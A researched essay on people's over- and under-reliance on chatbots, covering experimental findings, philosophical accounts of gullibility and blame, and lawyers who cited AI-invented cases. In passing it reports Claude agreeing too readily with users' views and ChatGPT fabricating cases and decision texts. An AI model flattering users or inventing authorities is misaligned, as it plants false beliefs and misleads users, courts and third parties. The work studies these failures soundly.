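For most questions she can therefore rely on rules of thumb. She can skip the check if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to fix, as with the pancakes. She should check if a mistake could do lasting harm and a good source is a few minutes away, or if one false claim would ruin a longer piece of work. She can also treat Lange's four exceptions as warning signs.

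Rules for when to check an AI's answers work better if they are based on what could go wrong rather than on the topic. Someone who followed the rule "check medical answers but not recipes" would not check instructions for bottling green beans at home, even though a mistake in them can lead to botulism, a rare and sometimes fatal form of food poisoning.

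## How people in fact rely on chatbots

A user who followed these rules would check an answer about her heart medicine but not one about pancakes. Researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether people accept a chatbot's right answers and reject its wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses the usual terms, "overreliance" for accepting a wrong answer and "underreliance" for rejecting a right one.

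### Measuring reliance

Counting how often people agree with a chatbot doesn't show how much they rely on it, since they may have reached the same answer on their own. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI advice, applies this objection even to counts of how often people follow correct advice. In many experiments, people therefore answer each question twice, before and after seeing the chatbot's answer, and researchers look at the cases where the person's first answer differed from the chatbot's.

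*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures of how well a person judges when to follow an AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of questions on which she switches to the right answer, among those she first got wrong and the AI got right. Relative self-reliance is the share on which she keeps her answer, among those she first got right and the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew when to follow the AI would score 100% on both.

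Suppose a woman answers 100 questions about medicines, then sees a chatbot's answers and can change her own. On 45 questions both are right at first, and on five both are wrong and she stays wrong. On 40 questions she is wrong and the chatbot is right. She switches to its answer on 32 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. On the last ten she is right and the chatbot is wrong. She keeps her answer on only three of them, so her relative self-reliance is 30%.

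Her score rose from 55 to 80, but she would have scored 85 by copying every answer. Where she and the chatbot disagreed, she accepted 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so she could hardly tell them apart. The share of right answers she accepted and the share of wrong ones she rejected add up to 110%. Someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin will total about 100%, and only someone who can distinguish good advice from bad will reliably do better.

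For numerical estimates, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice, the fraction of the way a person moves from their first estimate toward the chatbot's. If someone guesses that a jar holds 300 beans, the chatbot says 400 and they settle on 350, the weight is 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures show how far people follow advice, but that it is harder to measure whether they follow it appropriately. The terms also vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists one scheme in which switching from a wrong answer to a right one counts as "beneficial over-reliance".

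### Following a chatbot that is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They ran three experiments with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

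In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a university laboratory; 121 worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, and it added a short explanation each time. Those with access opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

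People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These two figures count everyone with access, whether or not they opened the chat.

The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. People working alone also got more than half of the questions wrong, so some of those who followed a wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. Participants didn't answer before consulting the chatbot, so we can't calculate their relative self-reliance. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is a better measure of how much it misled people.

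Correct advice raised people's scores by about 25 points. When the chatbot was right half of the time, people with access to it answered about 51% of the questions correctly, slightly more than those without it. On these figures, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time and people still followed it as readily. So their willingness to follow it was not obviously foolish, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

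The participants' confidence is harder to justify. It averaged 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and it was not significantly lower among people who received more wrong answers. Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate overall, but there was no reliable evidence that it made them worse at choosing which answers to follow.

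### Judging and using medical advice

People seem better at telling good advice from bad when asked to judge it. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain, heartburn and fever in children. The researchers considered ten of the answers accurate and five inaccurate, although no clinician checked their judgement. On average, 75% of participants thought an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% thought an inaccurate one was.

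Some errors were much harder to spot than others. Only 11% of participants believed the bad advice about heartburn, but 36% believed the bad advice about a headache with disturbed vision. Neither age nor confidence in understanding health information was significantly related to how much people trusted the answers.

These participants did far better than Shaw and Nave's, but the tasks were very different. Asking people whether advice is accurate invites them to look for mistakes, and the Cognitive Reflection Test has wrong answers that people find tempting. Denecke and Gabarron also asked about imaginary situations, so their survey shows what people said they would do.

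*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical situations and were asked what kind of care was needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

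Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group did about as well as the model users at choosing care and better at naming conditions.

Part of the problem was that people didn't use good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, but in roughly half of those conversations or more, the participant didn't list it. Participants appear to have relied too little on the models, though the models also made many poor suggestions. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models mentioned were on the doctors' list of relevant ones, compared with 38.7% of those that participants wrote down. Participants were therefore only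 slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

Participants also left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Measures of reliance would not detect this, because a user who asked about ibuprofen without mentioning her aspirin could accept a correct answer to her question and still come to harm.

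The models were inconsistent too. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Medical training may help people use a model well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students may have known which details mattered and what a sensible diagnosis would look like. But training isn't always enough. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

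### Distrust and use

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes earlier findings that people have reservations about advice once they know that an AI produced it, a tendency called algorithm aversion. By contrast, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study that found people often trusted AI medical advice more than doctors' advice, even when the AI's advice was wrong. Whether people know who wrote the advice may explain part of the difference.

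People can also be careful when the situation calls for it. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), participants used a chatbot during a game in which some players spread disinformation and others tried to catch them. Many checked its output against other sources, and few relied on it heavily. Players who spread disinformation did better when they edited the chatbot's text than when they used it unchanged. But a game about deception gives everyone a reason to be suspicious, and someone asking a chatbot about a sore back may not have one.

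Surveys suggest that people can worry about accuracy without asking a professional to check. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* surveyed 115 people, and 71 were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of medical information from AI. Only seven considered it more trustworthy than traditional sources. Yet 90 had never discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. Some of them may have checked it in other ways or had nothing to discuss, so the figure doesn't show that they believed what they read. Their worry may also have been too general to help them decide which answers to reject.

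When people also have a doctor's opinion, they seem to give it more weight than the chatbot's. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, respondents seldom sided with the AI when it disagreed with their doctor. Most asked the doctor to explain, interpreted the AI's answer in light of what the doctor said, or saw another doctor, so they were most at risk when they had only the chatbot's answer.

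### Reliance in real conversations

Experiments don't show how often people rely on chatbots too much in everyday life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. An automated system rated each conversation on whether it could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions that should reflect their own values.

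A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, of having acted against their own values. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

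The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The risk of false beliefs came most often from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and rarely from outright fabrication. Users seldom pushed back. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

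These figures don't measure how often people accept wrong answers. If someone takes ibuprofen with her aspirin because Claude said it was safe, and then closes the chat, nothing in the conversation will show that she was misled. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their counts of actual harm are probably too low. Sharma and McCain did their research at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

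People may check less when a chatbot's work looks finished. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", a separate piece of work such as a document or a program, with 8,621 in which it didn't. When Claude produced an artifact, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask it to explain its reasoning. As PYMNTS's *Classrooms Turn AI Into a Lesson in Collaboration* notes, the index records only what happens in the chat. People may be more likely to check finished work elsewhere, for instance by running a program to see whether it works.

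### What changes people's reliance

An intervention that makes people reject more wrong answers can also make them reject more right ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested for both effects with 400 participants. Each answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes deliberately wrong. They earned a small bonus for good answers.

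One group saw the advice unmodified. A second also saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, and a third saw the advice with highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth group received an "implicit answer", which was guidance they had to use to work out the recommended answer themselves.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and links to sources. 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from Theta, an invented chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people online, about half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

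| Intervention | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Fewer | Generally fewer, but with a net benefit on the logic questions | Bo and colleagues |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | Smallest effect of the three | Smallest effect of the three | Bo and colleagues |
| Implicit answer | Fewer | Generally fewer, and people took longer | Bo and colleagues |
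| Explanation | More | More | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* |
| Links to sources | Fewer | More | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* |
| Payment and feedback | Down from 80% to 58% | Up from 88% to 92% | Shaw and Nave |

Disclaimers are easy to add, but their effects are uneven. Bo and colleagues found a net benefit on the logic questions and none on the jars. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The survey can't show which kind of disclaimer works best, because the wording varied and the same answer wasn't tested with and without one.

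A small drop in how often people accept a chatbot's right answers can outweigh a large drop in how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose a disclaimer leads the woman who answered 100 questions to keep her answer on five of the ten questions where she was right and the chatbot was wrong, up from three. It also leads her to switch on only 28 of the 40 where the chatbot was right, down from 32. She avoids two mistakes but makes four new ones, so her score falls from 80 to 78. Because the chatbot was right in four out of five of their disagreements, her relative self-reliance has to rise by four percentage points to offset each point she loses in relative AI reliance.

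This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. A warning that leads her to reject several right answers could still be worthwhile on questions about her heart medicine, where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

Explanations make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones. They helped people resist wrong answers only when they contained inconsistencies that revealed the error. Links were better at helping people resist wrong answers in this experiment, perhaps because they gave people something to check, but they increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did. Expressions of uncertainty can also help, as Steyvers and colleagues found, but only if the chatbot uses them when it is likely to be wrong.

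People might rely less on a chatbot if they answer the question themselves first. Bo and colleagues had everyone do this because they thought showing the advice with the question could make over-reliance look artificially high. No group saw the advice straight away, so their experiment doesn't show how much answering first helps or how many of the chatbot's right answers it leads people to reject.

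Payment and feedback improved people's choices both when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong, but ordinary users rarely get either. The user with the sore back, for example, isn't told that an answer was wrong as soon as she accepts it. Because the experiment combined payment and feedback, we don't know whether people improved because they tried harder or because they learned to trust the chatbot less. If the feedback was responsible, people might benefit from training on questions with known answers, but researchers would need to test whether they stayed as careful once the feedback stopped. Even with payment and feedback, frequent users of the chatbot got 84.8% of questions right when it was right and 40.6% when it was wrong.

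### How far the results carry over

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half of the time, on questions chosen because people find them tricky. Outside the study, most people ask about things that chatbots answer much more accurately, so accepting answers by habit would mislead them less often. They also have more at stake than 20 cents and can look things up, which Shaw and Nave asked their online participants not to do. These differences make it risky to apply the 79.8% figure to someone asking about her medicines.

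Companies have also released more capable models since Bean and colleagues collected their data, between August and October 2024. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether the people using them will do better too. A model might solve the problem of missing information by asking about other medicines before answering, but not just by knowing more medicine.

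Greater accuracy would help even people who never learn to spot mistakes. If a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and a user accepts 80% of its wrong answers, she will be misled by 16% of its answers. If its error rate falls to 5% and she is no better at spotting errors, she will be misled by 4%, and by no more than 5% even if she accepts everything. But the remaining errors may be harder to notice, and she will have fewer chances to learn what they look like.

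## When reliance is gullible and when it is blameworthy

Shaw and Nave's participants followed about four in five of the chatbot's wrong answers, but this doesn't show how many of them were gullible. Someone who has mostly seen chatbots get things right has some reason to go along with them. To judge a person's reliance, we have to know what evidence she had and what else she could have done.

### Three accounts of gullibility

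Defining gullibility as believing what one hears without evidence that it is true wrongly counts many people as gullible, including every toddler who believes her parents. This simple definition also leaves out some people who are gullible. Suppose a chatbot has given a user fifty correct answers, so she has good evidence for the next one. If she then sees it contradict itself about ibuprofen and keeps trusting it anyway, she is gullible despite that evidence.

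Anti-reductionists can instead define gullibility as insensitivity to defeaters. This fits the user who believed her app after it had contradicted itself the same morning. But someone who has lived only among honest people may never have had a defeater to ignore, yet she is already gullible if she would believe the first swindler she met. The definition therefore has to cover how a person would respond to signs of falsehood, as well as how she has responded so far.

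A definition of gullibility also has to say which signs a person should notice. Due sensitivity is a more sensible standard than noticing the signs of a lie. It requires noticing what an ordinary person in the same position could notice, such as a contradiction or a broken link. Requiring people to notice the signs of a lie would make nearly everyone gullible, at least if Michaelian is right that monitoring speakers works no better than trusting them blindly.

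In psychology, Teunisse (2022) describes gullibility as a vulnerability to being manipulated. Teunisse, Case and colleagues (2020), in *I should have known better*, developed a 12-item questionnaire about how easily people are persuaded and how insensitive they are to cues that someone is untrustworthy. They tested it on scam victims and members of the Skeptics Society. Because people rate themselves, someone who misses such cues may not report missing them.

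It seems that a person can be gullible even when nobody is manipulating her. A user who ignores many warning signs and believes a chatbot's false claim about aspirin seems gullible, although nobody profits from her belief as a scammer would. The view that gullibility requires a manipulator works better for a chatbot that someone has set up to persuade people. Even then, a person is easy to exploit largely because she misses signs of untrustworthiness, and Teunisse suggests that missing such signs may be central to gullibility.

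Some of what looks like gullibility may be people accepting claims that fit what they already believe. Mercier (2017) argues that people accept bad information mostly for this reason, and less often because they defer too much to others. This is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding that the risk of false beliefs came most often from Claude agreeing too readily with users. Someone who believes a chatbot because it agrees with her may not trust chatbots much, and might reject its next answer if it disagreed.

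### Blaming someone for a belief

Gullibility is a disposition, whereas people usually blame someone for a particular failing. In *What is epistemic blame?* (2018), Brown discusses Maud, a character invented by the philosopher Laurence BonJour. Maud's reliable clairvoyance leads her to believe that the President is in New York. She has no evidence that she is clairvoyant, and the television is showing apparently live pictures of him in Washington. She understands the evidence against her belief but dismisses it. Her friends may get angry and ask how she can be so stupid, but they wouldn't punish her or expect an apology. Brown concludes that they blame her, though not morally. Brown develops the point in *Epistemically blameworthy belief* (2019), arguing that a person can be blameworthy for a belief without being morally or socially blameworthy.

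The survey article *Epistemic Blame* compares four theories of what such blame is. Suppose the user with the sore back took ibuprofen with her aspirin after the chatbot gave her contradictory answers, and her sister finds out. On the emotion-based theory, her sister blames her by feeling something like indignation, but indignation seems too strong a response to most mistakes in reasoning. On Brown's theory, her sister wishes the user hadn't formed her belief so badly, and this wish disposes her to reproach the user or ask for her reasons. But people can also blame a rival for a mistake they are glad the rival made.

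In Cameron Boult's theory, a woman's sister blames her by changing their relationship, for instance by no longer taking her word about medicines. Some critics think this is too mild to count as blame. Adam Piovarchy starts from the purpose of blame, which he takes to be teaching people to respond to evidence. Critics can ask whether blame is the best way to teach them.

Other philosophers doubt that epistemic blame exists, partly because people can't choose their beliefs at will. This doubt matters less for chatbot users than it might seem, because much of the criticism they might face is for not doing something they could have chosen to do, such as opening a link or phoning a pharmacist.

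### Justification and excuse

Brown imagines two people who reach the same false belief through the same fallacy. One has learned to avoid the fallacy and can recognise it. The other has never been taught about it and couldn't see the mistake for herself. Both beliefs are unjustified if justification requires good reasoning, but only the first person is blameworthy. It would be unfair to rebuke the second even if a rebuke would improve her reasoning.

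The feverish user who believed her app at three in the morning likewise had an excuse but no justification. *Epistemic Blame isn’t Relationship Modification* objects that Boult's theory can't distinguish excuse from justification. The user's sister might stop relying on anything the user looked up that night, while agreeing that the user wasn't at fault. If losing trust in someone amounted to blaming them, the sister would still be blaming the user.

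Conversely, a user may be blameworthy even though her belief is justified. Brown points out that on a simple reliabilist theory, a belief from a reliable process is justified even if the believer ignores evidence against it. If a chatbot is reliable about painkillers, a user who believes it while dismissing a leaflet that contradicts it could have a justified belief and still deserve blame. Most people would find it more natural to say that the leaflet defeats her justification, but she is open to criticism on either view.

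### What a person should have known

People often criticise someone for not having evidence. Sanford Goldberg, in *Should have known*, holds that a person should have known something if she didn't know it and others could legitimately expect her to be in a position that required knowing it. Such expectations can come from her role or from what people owe each other more generally. Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, illustrates Goldberg's view with a doctor who still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers because she hasn't kept up with the evidence that bacteria cause them. Her patients can expect her to have read that evidence.

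The expectation has to come from the standards of the practice, not just from what usually happens in it. Goldberg notes that most football players run fast, but that the rules don't entitle anyone to expect them to. A court, by contrast, may expect a lawyer to confirm that the cases she cites exist, because her job requires it, and could still expect this if most lawyers had stopped checking.

Simion objects that social expectations can be bad. If a society expected people to disbelieve victims of sexual assault, its members could ignore good testimony without falling short of anyone's expectations. Chatbots raise a milder version of this problem. If everyone came to accept that nobody checks their answers, Goldberg's view might imply that nobody should have known about an error, even one that a single click would have revealed. Expectations therefore can't be the only standard, and the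 stakes and the ease of checking should count too.

Philosophers also disagree about whether evidence a person should have had weakens the justification for a belief she formed without it. Goldberg holds that it does, so on his view the doctor's belief about ulcers is not justified. *Against normative defeat* (2021) argues against this view. One could say instead that the doctor's belief fits the evidence she has, but that she inquired carelessly. Which description is right makes little difference to blame.

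Goldberg adds that someone who should have known something isn't always to blame for not knowing it, since blame requires more than falling short of what others can expect of her. "Should" here reflects those expectations, so he even allows that she may have had no reasonable way to find out.

### Four conditions for blame

These arguments suggest that a person deserves blame for relying too much on a chatbot only if all of the following are true:

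1. A sign of trouble was available to her.
2. She was able to notice the sign and understand it.
3. She could have checked the answer at a reasonable cost.
4. The stakes or her role called for a check.

She can't have been insensitive to signs of trouble if there were none. She must be able to understand the sign because, as Brown argues, it is unfair to rebuke people for mistakes they can't recognise. A check has to be feasible because nobody can fairly blame her for not doing something she couldn't do. The last condition combines Goldberg's point about roles with the rule for checking, under which even an easy check may not be worth making.

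When more is at stake, a weaker sign that the AI may be wrong is enough reason to check. The general knowledge that chatbots make things up gives a cook little reason to check a pancake recipe, but it gives a lawyer enough reason to check a case before citing it.

A person also shouldn't escape blame by avoiding the signs. If she never opens a chatbot's links because she suspects they won't support what it says, the signs she would have found count against her.

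### Seven ways of relying on a chatbot

The table applies the conditions to six ways of trusting a chatbot too readily, or at least without checking, and one way of trusting it too little. Philosophers who deny that chatbots can testify ask for much the same evidence as local reductionists, so the two views share a column.

| Pattern | Reductionist or no-testimony view | Anti-reductionist view | Is blame appropriate? |
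|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on an unchecked answer about pancakes | Justified if she has evidence that the chatbot is reliable about recipes | Justified unless something seems wrong | No, because little is at stake |
| Keeping a belief after seeing the chatbot make an error on the same subject | Unjustified unless her other evidence outweighs the error | Unjustified unless she can answer the doubt | Yes, if a mistake mattered and she could have checked |
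| Taking the chatbot's word that it has checked | Unjustified, because the assurance comes from the source in question | Unjustified once she has a reason to doubt the chatbot | Yes for a professional, but often not for someone who doesn't know that such assurances can be false |
| Asking again until it agrees with her | Unjustified, because the earlier answers are evidence too | Unjustified, because the earlier answers are defeaters | Usually, because she saw the earlier answers |
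| Trusting a chatbot that cannot search the web about today's opening hours | Unjustified | Justified only if she has no reason to think it lacks the information | Only if she could have known about the limitation and a mistake mattered |
| Passing its claim on as her own | Depends on her evidence for it | Depends on whether she has a reason for doubt | More readily than for a private belief, because others will rely on her |
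| Rejecting an answer that a reputable page supports | Unjustified without a good reason for doubt | Unjustified without a good reason for doubt | Yes, if she understood the support and the answer mattered |

On Pritchard's view, a user who relies only on the chatbot lacks knowledge in all of the first six cases. His view therefore doesn't separate the harmless cases from the bad ones.

Asking again can be a good test, but only if the user counts every answer. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example, which says "yes" to 98% of safe combinations and 10% of unsafe ones, answers independently each time. If two medicines are unsafe together and the user asks up to five times, stopping at the first "yes", she has a 41% chance of getting one. A "yes" obtained this way is only about 2.4 times as likely when the medicines are safe as when they are unsafe, compared with 9.8 times for a "yes" to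 a single question.

She has also seen the answers she didn't like. If she was 90% confident that the medicines were safe and got a "no" followed by a "yes", her confidence should fall to about 66%. If she stops at the "yes" and forgets the "no", she will be more confident than she was at the start. Because she saw the "no", she can't claim that no sign was available. If Mercier is right, she mainly lacks a willingness to hear that she is wrong.

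When a user passes on a chatbot's claim, her listener can lose evidence about how reliable it is. The user's sister, for example, can be wary of an answer she sees the chatbot give, but if she hears it from the user, she may assume the user learned it from a pharmacist. The user can avoid this by saying where the claim came from.

Rejecting a good answer can be as bad as accepting a poor one. Suppose a chatbot says that ibuprofen and paracetamol are safe together and links to an NHS page that agrees. A user who reads the page and still rejects the answer because "AI lies" has, like Maud, understood good evidence and dismissed it. Levy (2022) observes in *In Trust We Trust* that trust is valuable because people learn so much from what others tell them. A user who refuses to trust anything loses much of that benefit.

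### Invented court cases

Lawyers who cite cases a chatbot made up are the clearest example of blameworthy reliance. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, describes the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*. Magnus's story about a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its citations were real is based on this case.

Lawyers at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman represented a passenger who was suing the airline Avianca over a personal injury. They needed federal precedents to oppose a motion to dismiss the claim but had trouble finding them through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. Their submission cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations and citations to other cases.

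When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those copies too, and they contained more false citations. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

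The four conditions help separate two stages of the lawyers' conduct. When the lawyers first used ChatGPT, few people had heard of invented citations, so they had less warning than a lawyer would have today. But they were still responsible for making sure that the cases existed. Once the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers had a clear sign of trouble that any lawyer could understand, and they could have looked for the decisions in the courts' own records. Instead, they asked ChatGPT for copies, which again relied on ChatGPT to confirm its own output. Judge Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. He imposed the sanctions partly because they had "doubled down" instead of correcting the record.

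In England, the High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde*, decided in June 2025. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his own client's research, done partly with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators but didn't begin contempt proceedings. The solicitor got the citations from his client and not directly from a chatbot, but this is a poor excuse, because clients rely on solicitors to know the law and his client had no comparable duty to the court.

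The number of known cases has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 in 12 countries in 2025, using Charlotin's database. The database listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Vaquill, a software vendor, found 2,184 there in October, 1,492 of them in the United States. That is about five more a day since May. Some of the growth may come from people finding older cases. The count also includes litigants who had no lawyer, and it doesn't show how often lawyers use AI without problems. But Charlotin mostly limits the database to cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so many others have probably gone unnoticed.

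Courts now have less patience with lawyers who plead ignorance. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, writing that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. A lawyer can therefore be right about the law and still deserve blame for how she supported her claim.

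Invented citations also harm people who never relied on the chatbot. Judge Linda Kevins of New York's Supreme Court warned that they waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money, and may damage the reputations of the judges named in them. This helps explain why a lawyer's role calls for checking citations even when she is happy to risk her own reputation.

Specialised legal research tools retrieve real cases before they answer, but they still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Varun Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that such tools do so 17% to 33% of the time. Even at the lower rate, a lawyer who asks five questions has about a 61% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer, if the errors are independent. Using a specialised tool is more careful than using a general chatbot, but with these figures published, it doesn't replace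 reading the cases. UNC Law Library also mentions a new court rule in a southern US state that requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

### A litigant, a child and a person in distress

People who represent themselves in court face the same stakes as people with lawyers but lack legal training. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an Australian appeal decided in May 2023, an unrepresented man cited authorities that didn't exist. The court suspected that an AI program had helped him. It dismissed his appeal but, Charlotin notes, imposed no penalty because he was representing himself. A court in Maine was stricter the following month, dismissing the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited two invented cases and ordering the litigant to pay legal fees and costs.

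Both courts had to disregard the false citations, whoever was to blame for them. Whether to punish the litigant is a separate question. Someone who has never used a legal database may not know how to look up a case, or that a convincing case name can be invented. But once the other side says it can't find a case, even a layperson understands that something may be wrong. If she then insists the case is real without looking for it, her lack of training excuses much less.

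Children may not yet understand what makes a source trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built chatbots. Some of the younger ones deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, reasoning that the chatbots did what they were built to do. Learners aged 10 to 13 also made their chatbots sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did, but these groups had only 24 and 15 members, so the difference may not hold more widely.

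A child who thinks of trustworthiness this way could see a wrong answer without taking it as a reason for doubt. She resembles Brown's reasoner who was never taught about the fallacy, so it would be unfair to blame her and more useful to teach her. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners often missed a chatbot's errors but adopted fewer wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty.

An adult in distress may know all this and be unable to apply it. Suppose a man whose wife has just moved out shows a chatbot her messages late at night, and it agrees with him that she is having an affair. On another day he might have noticed that he had told it only his side. His distress largely excuses his belief that night, but it excuses him less if he still believes it a month later, when he is calmer and has talked to friends who know her.

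His wife may still feel wronged. Brown accepts that a person could resent a lover for suspecting her of an affair on too little evidence, and could ask for an apology. The harm to his wife gives her a moral complaint that Maud's friends don't have. His distress may lead her to forgive him, but it doesn't make the belief fair to her.

### Do habits excuse?

Many users accept a chatbot's answers out of habit. The chatbot almost always gives a fluent reply, which encourages the habit, and after a year a user may accept its answers almost without thinking.

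Brown argues that a belief can come from a bad habit of thought without being blameworthy. Her two reasoners had the same bad habit, but only one had the training and ability to avoid it. The same applies to habits that a product encourages. A user who has never seen her chatbot make a mistake has had little chance to learn a better habit, so much of her reliance is excusable. A user whose chatbot has misled her about medicines before has less of an excuse.

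Shaw and Nave's results count against the view that people can't be blamed for relying on AI when the habit is strong enough to be automatic. With payment and immediate feedback, their participants followed noticeably fewer wrong answers, so many people can do better in the right conditions. But ordinary users get neither, and it would be unfair to expect them to overcome the habit by effort alone.

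Some philosophers hold people responsible for beliefs that they control only indirectly. A lawyer may be unable to stop a polished brief from seeming reliable, but she can decide in advance to open every cited case before she files. She has the time and training to set up such a routine, and her clients and the court can expect one. A child can't be expected to design one, and a man in distress may not think of it until the next morning. Even when a habit excuses the user, the developer's share of the fault has to be judged separately.

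## Whether a user's over-reliance relieves the developer

Suppose the user with the sore back meets all four conditions for blame. She saw the chatbot contradict itself about another medicine and understood that this was a bad sign. She could easily have phoned a pharmacist, and she knew that her aspirin protected her heart. She still believed the chatbot when it said she could add ibuprofen, and some weeks later she had a heart attack that the aspirin would have prevented. A notice under the chat box said that answers could contain mistakes. The developer's own tests had shown that its model often got this pair of medicines wrong.

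Many people would say the user was responsible for what happened, but this could mean several things. In his lecture notes *Health Care and Responsibility*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2019) lists four kinds of claim about responsibility: those that affirm an obligation, those that limit one, those that justify blame, and those that say who has the authority to decide. Someone who calls the user responsible may be blaming her for believing the chatbot so readily, or may mean that the developer owes her nothing. The blame is fair in this case, but the developer may still owe her something.

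### The case for leaving the result with the user

The notice warned the user that the chatbot made mistakes, and she knew better than the developer how a mistake about her heart medicine could harm her. She is also an adult with a right to decide what risks to take with her own body. A developer that made everyone confirm each answer with a professional would be treating her like a child and wasting the time of people with low-risk questions, such as how to make pancakes.

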